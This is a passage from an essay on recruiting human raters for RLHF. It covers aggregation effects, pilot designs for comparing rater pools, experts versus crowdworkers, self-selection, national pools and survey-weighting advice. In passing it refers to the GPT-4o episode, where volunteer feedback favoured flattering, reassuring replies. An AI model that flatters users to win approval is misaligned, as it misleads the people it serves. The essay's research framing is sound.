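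Elections enlarge majorities too, and a single-seat election does so as much as possible, giving the whole seat to a party with 51% of the vote. But a party that rises from 52% to 55% gains nothing more, while in the earlier examples the same rise in support for reply X takes the ideal model from giving X 69% of the time to 88%. A new pool of raters can therefore change how often the model gives each reply, even if the majority prefers the same reply in every pair. The effect is small for lopsided pairs, because the model still gives X almost every time when support falls from 90% to 85%.

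The comparison with elections fails most clearly when a model can give different users different answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a 2026 review, treats the choice of target as the central statistical problem. The target could be an average over everyone, the preference of one subgroup, a personalised preference, or a compromise that holds up across groups. If a developer wants to serve religious and secular users separately, each group needs enough raters, but its share of the pool hardly matters. A group with 2% of users may need as many raters as one with 40%. Serving groups separately doesn't help with decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether to explain how to make a bomb.

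### A pilot with a few hundred pairs

All three recruitment choices call for the same basic pilot. Two pools judge the same pairs under the same instructions, and the developer compares how often raters disagree across the pools with how often they disagree within each one. If raters can't record a tie, then for any one pair

disagreement across pools − average disagreement within pools = (p − q)²

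where p and q are the shares of the two pools that choose reply X. Suppose 60% of one pool and 40% of the other choose X. Two raters from the same pool disagree 48% of the time, and two from different pools disagree 52% of the time. The gap is 4 points, which is 0.2 squared. Averaging this gap over many pairs and taking the square root gives the typical difference between the pools.

The example also shows why the pilot has to be precise, because the two pools prefer opposite replies but their raters disagree only slightly more across pools than within them. Getting that precision takes fewer ratings if many raters judge each of a few pairs. To detect a typical difference of 10 points on evenly split pairs, a developer would need about 7,500 pairs and 30,000 ratings with two raters from each pool per pair, but only about 210 pairs and 4,200 ratings with ten. Each pool should contain far more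 than ten people, assigned to pairs at random, so that one unusual person's preferences aren't mistaken for a national trait.

The developer also needs to know whether the pools differ in a consistent direction. It can mark which reply in each pair is more cautious, more detailed or more flattering, then compare how often each pool chooses that reply. A pilot of this size should reveal a consistent difference of about four percentage points, if individual raters' habits don't vary too much.

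A cheaper check, which needs only one pool of raters, is whether those raters differ from one another in stable ways. If they don't, recruiting different people of the same kind can't change much. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate stable differences between raters from disagreement over confusing items. When confusing items cause most of the disagreement, it recommends spending on clearer items and instructions. When differences between raters cause most of it, the paper recommends collecting repeat ratings and more information about each rater, and keeping the disagreement in the data.

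Chew and colleagues studied 500 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled the items and then judged whether each label was acceptable. Their willingness to accept labels varied about as much as the items' difficulty (variances of 1.16 and 0.94). Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable individual interpretations. That seems too strong with only four people, especially as they differed mostly in how strict they were, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same reply when comparing two.

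Developers rarely publish even basic figures of this kind. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers which found that most gave no statistics on agreement between raters in their methodology sections.

### Experts or crowdworkers

Expertise should matter most where a wrong reply looks better than a right one, as when it confidently gives the wrong dosage or leaves an important exception out of legal advice. It should matter least for tone. Specialists are expensive and scarce, as Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note, but a developer doesn't need them for every prompt. If a specialist's rating costs ten times as much as a crowdworker's, using specialists for every prompt multiplies the bill by ten, while using them for a tenth of the prompts roughly doubles it.

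A developer can run a pilot to compare how well specialists and crowdworkers catch errors. The developer takes correct replies, writes smoother versions that each contain one serious mistake, and counts how often each group prefers the mistaken version. The pilot should also include crowdworkers who have extra time and access to reference works. If they catch as many errors as the specialists, the developer can save money by paying crowdworkers for the extra time instead of hiring specialists.

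The pilot should include more than one kind of specialist, such as trainees and consultants. If these groups differ from each other as much as they do from crowdworkers, "expert" is too broad a category to recruit by.

### Open participation or a drawn sample

How people come to take part should matter most on subjects that move some of them to volunteer. Political prompts could attract an unusual group, as Labour's £3 vote did. Personal conversations could too, because the people who click a feedback button may be those who most enjoyed being reassured. The effect is probably much smaller for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula.

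Volunteers' ratings are nearly free, while recruiting a random sample costs money. Many people don't want to rate replies, and survey researchers find it increasingly hard to recruit representative samples. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee more accurate results either. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter present a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison in which the best opt-in sample was off by an average of 5.8 points across 20 benchmarks, while Pew's own randomly recruited panel was off by 7.8.

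To measure self-selection, a developer could pick users at random, offer them a small reward for rating a reply, and send reminders. It could then compare how often these users and unprompted volunteers rate flattering replies highly. Both groups would be judging replies in their own conversations, so the comparison would separate the effect of volunteering from the effect of the setting, which was not possible in the GPT-4o episode. The developer could also compare people who answer at once with those who answer only after two reminders. If their ratings differ, the people who never answer may differ even more.

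*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) checked whether one convenient group can represent the public. It put the same questions about values to a sample of 743 Americans matched to the census, to crowdworkers who had probably labelled data for AI, and to people who build AI systems.

### One country or several

Nationality should matter most on religion, national politics, history, insults, humour and local law, and less on everyday requests, where Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread of values in five countries. Recruiting abroad requires translation and local staff to check the work, and the same budget has to cover more countries, leaving fewer raters in each. A random sample of 2,000 raters in one country has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on an evenly split question. Dividing those raters equally among five countries leaves 400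 in each and raises the margin for each country to about 5 points.

In the pilot, the two national pools should judge translations of the same pairs of replies, chosen so that the replies in each pair differ in values. Randomly assigning bilingual raters to one language or the other would show how much of any difference in judgments comes from the language. The developer should also balance the pools by education, or it might compare graduates in one country with the general public in the other.

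### Representation, competence or range

These pilots can show how much two pools differ, but not which one a developer should prefer. Coyne argues that the pool should mirror the affected public on questions that facts can't settle, where a small group's decision should bind others only if the group represents them, like a "mini-legislature". In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further. They regard the variety of human judgments as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*), and want the pool to reflect the diversity of the target population for that reason.

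A rater pool that mirrors the public also reproduces its majorities. A group that makes up 3% of the population would supply about one person in a randomly drawn team of 40, and 30% of such teams would have none. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose on one question can win on another. A minority with the same unusual preference across many prompts may never win.

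Supporters of competence worry instead that errors made from ignorance don't always cancel out. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites, if 11 independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each is right 40% of the time, because the wrong reply is more attractive, the majority's accuracy drops to about 25%, and adding more such raters lowers it further. Coyne accepts that a developer may exclude people without the relevant knowledge when it wants evidence about facts. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter likewise rank expertise above representativeness for niche tasks.

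But competent raters may not share a standard, so the developer still has to choose whose standard to follow. The disagreement among Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists supports this objection. The objection is weaker for a question like the correct dose of a medicine, where the experts' knowledge matters more than their philosophy.

The third view is that a pool needs a range of perspectives, whatever share of the public holds each one. Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) defend it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, arguing that people often notice the blind spots in one view only by comparing it with another. Their example is the study of primates, where researchers emphasised the role of males in social hierarchies until more women entered the field. One person can be enough to point out such a mistake, so a group may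 deserve more places than its share of the public would give it.

Ordinary training counts votes, so if one rater in 40 notices that a reply could endanger people with an eating disorder, the other 39 outvote that person. A range of raters is useful only if they can give reasons and someone has to consider them. Barman and colleagues suggest discussions in which raters revise their judgments, and other formats that preserve conflicting views. These methods take more time and money. They also give up the independence that the jury theorem requires, because people who hear each other's arguments may start to make the same mistakes.

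Barman and colleagues also want to limit which values count, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point. Such limits would exclude some views that members of the public hold, so a developer can't follow this advice and mirror the public exactly. Whoever sets the limits has a power much like that of the MPs who decide which candidates party members may vote for.

Developers could resolve part of the dispute by collecting separate ratings for accuracy, offensiveness and tone, as Coyne recommends. But separate ratings don't settle some questions, such as his example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. Someone who favors choosing raters for competence could object that a representative group might vote to withhold a fact. Coyne's position is easier to defend when declining to answer does little harm, as may be the case when users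 can easily look up the answer. It would be much harder to defend for a question about vaccine safety.

### Advice from survey research

Before recruiting raters, a developer has to define the population they should represent. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that this could be the model's users or everyone it affects, and they leave the choice open. The answer can greatly change the pool. If a developer recruited in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India in proportion to population, about two thirds of its raters would be Indian. If each country counted equally, as the three sections did in Labour's old system, only a fifth would be.

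The next step is to compare that population with the people the developer can reach. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes over-coverage, where the recruitment list includes people outside the population, from under-coverage, where it leaves some members out. A developer whose product is for pensioners could have both problems if it recruits through a crowdwork platform. Some people take part but refuse to answer sensitive questions, so the developer should record which prompts each rater skips.

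Quotas help only if they use traits that predict the ratings. Balancing a pool by age does not improve the ratings on a topic where young and old people agree. Eckman, Ma and colleagues advise finding out which traits affect both who takes part and how people rate. The developer then records those traits for each rater, gets population figures for the same traits from a census or a good survey, and calculates weights. Raters sometimes give false answers about themselves, for example to protect their privacy, and weighting by those answers would add errors.

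To reach missing groups, Xu and colleagues recommend several recruitment channels. Survey organizers also appeal to public spirit, offer small gifts and send repeated reminders. Instructions can drive people away, so Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suggest writing them at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old and testing them on a small group first. A developer that wants older or less educated raters may get more of them by simplifying the screen they use than by placing another advertisement.

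If gaps remain, the developer can weight the ratings. Eckman, Ma and colleagues did this by copying ratings from the underrepresented group until both groups had equal numbers. In their simulation, this brought the model's estimates for offensive language close to those from a balanced pool. The results for hate speech were unstable, probably because few tweets counted as hate speech. On the tweets that divided people most, copying seemed to help with both offensive language and hate speech. But the simulation had only two groups, and the researchers knew who belonged to each.

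A rater pool that suits one population may not suit another. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* notes that collecting a new sample for each population avoids the mismatch but requires a lot of data. A company that launches its model in a new country could first ask raters there to judge a few hundred of its existing response pairs, then buy a full set of new ratings only for topics where their ratings differ from the original ones.
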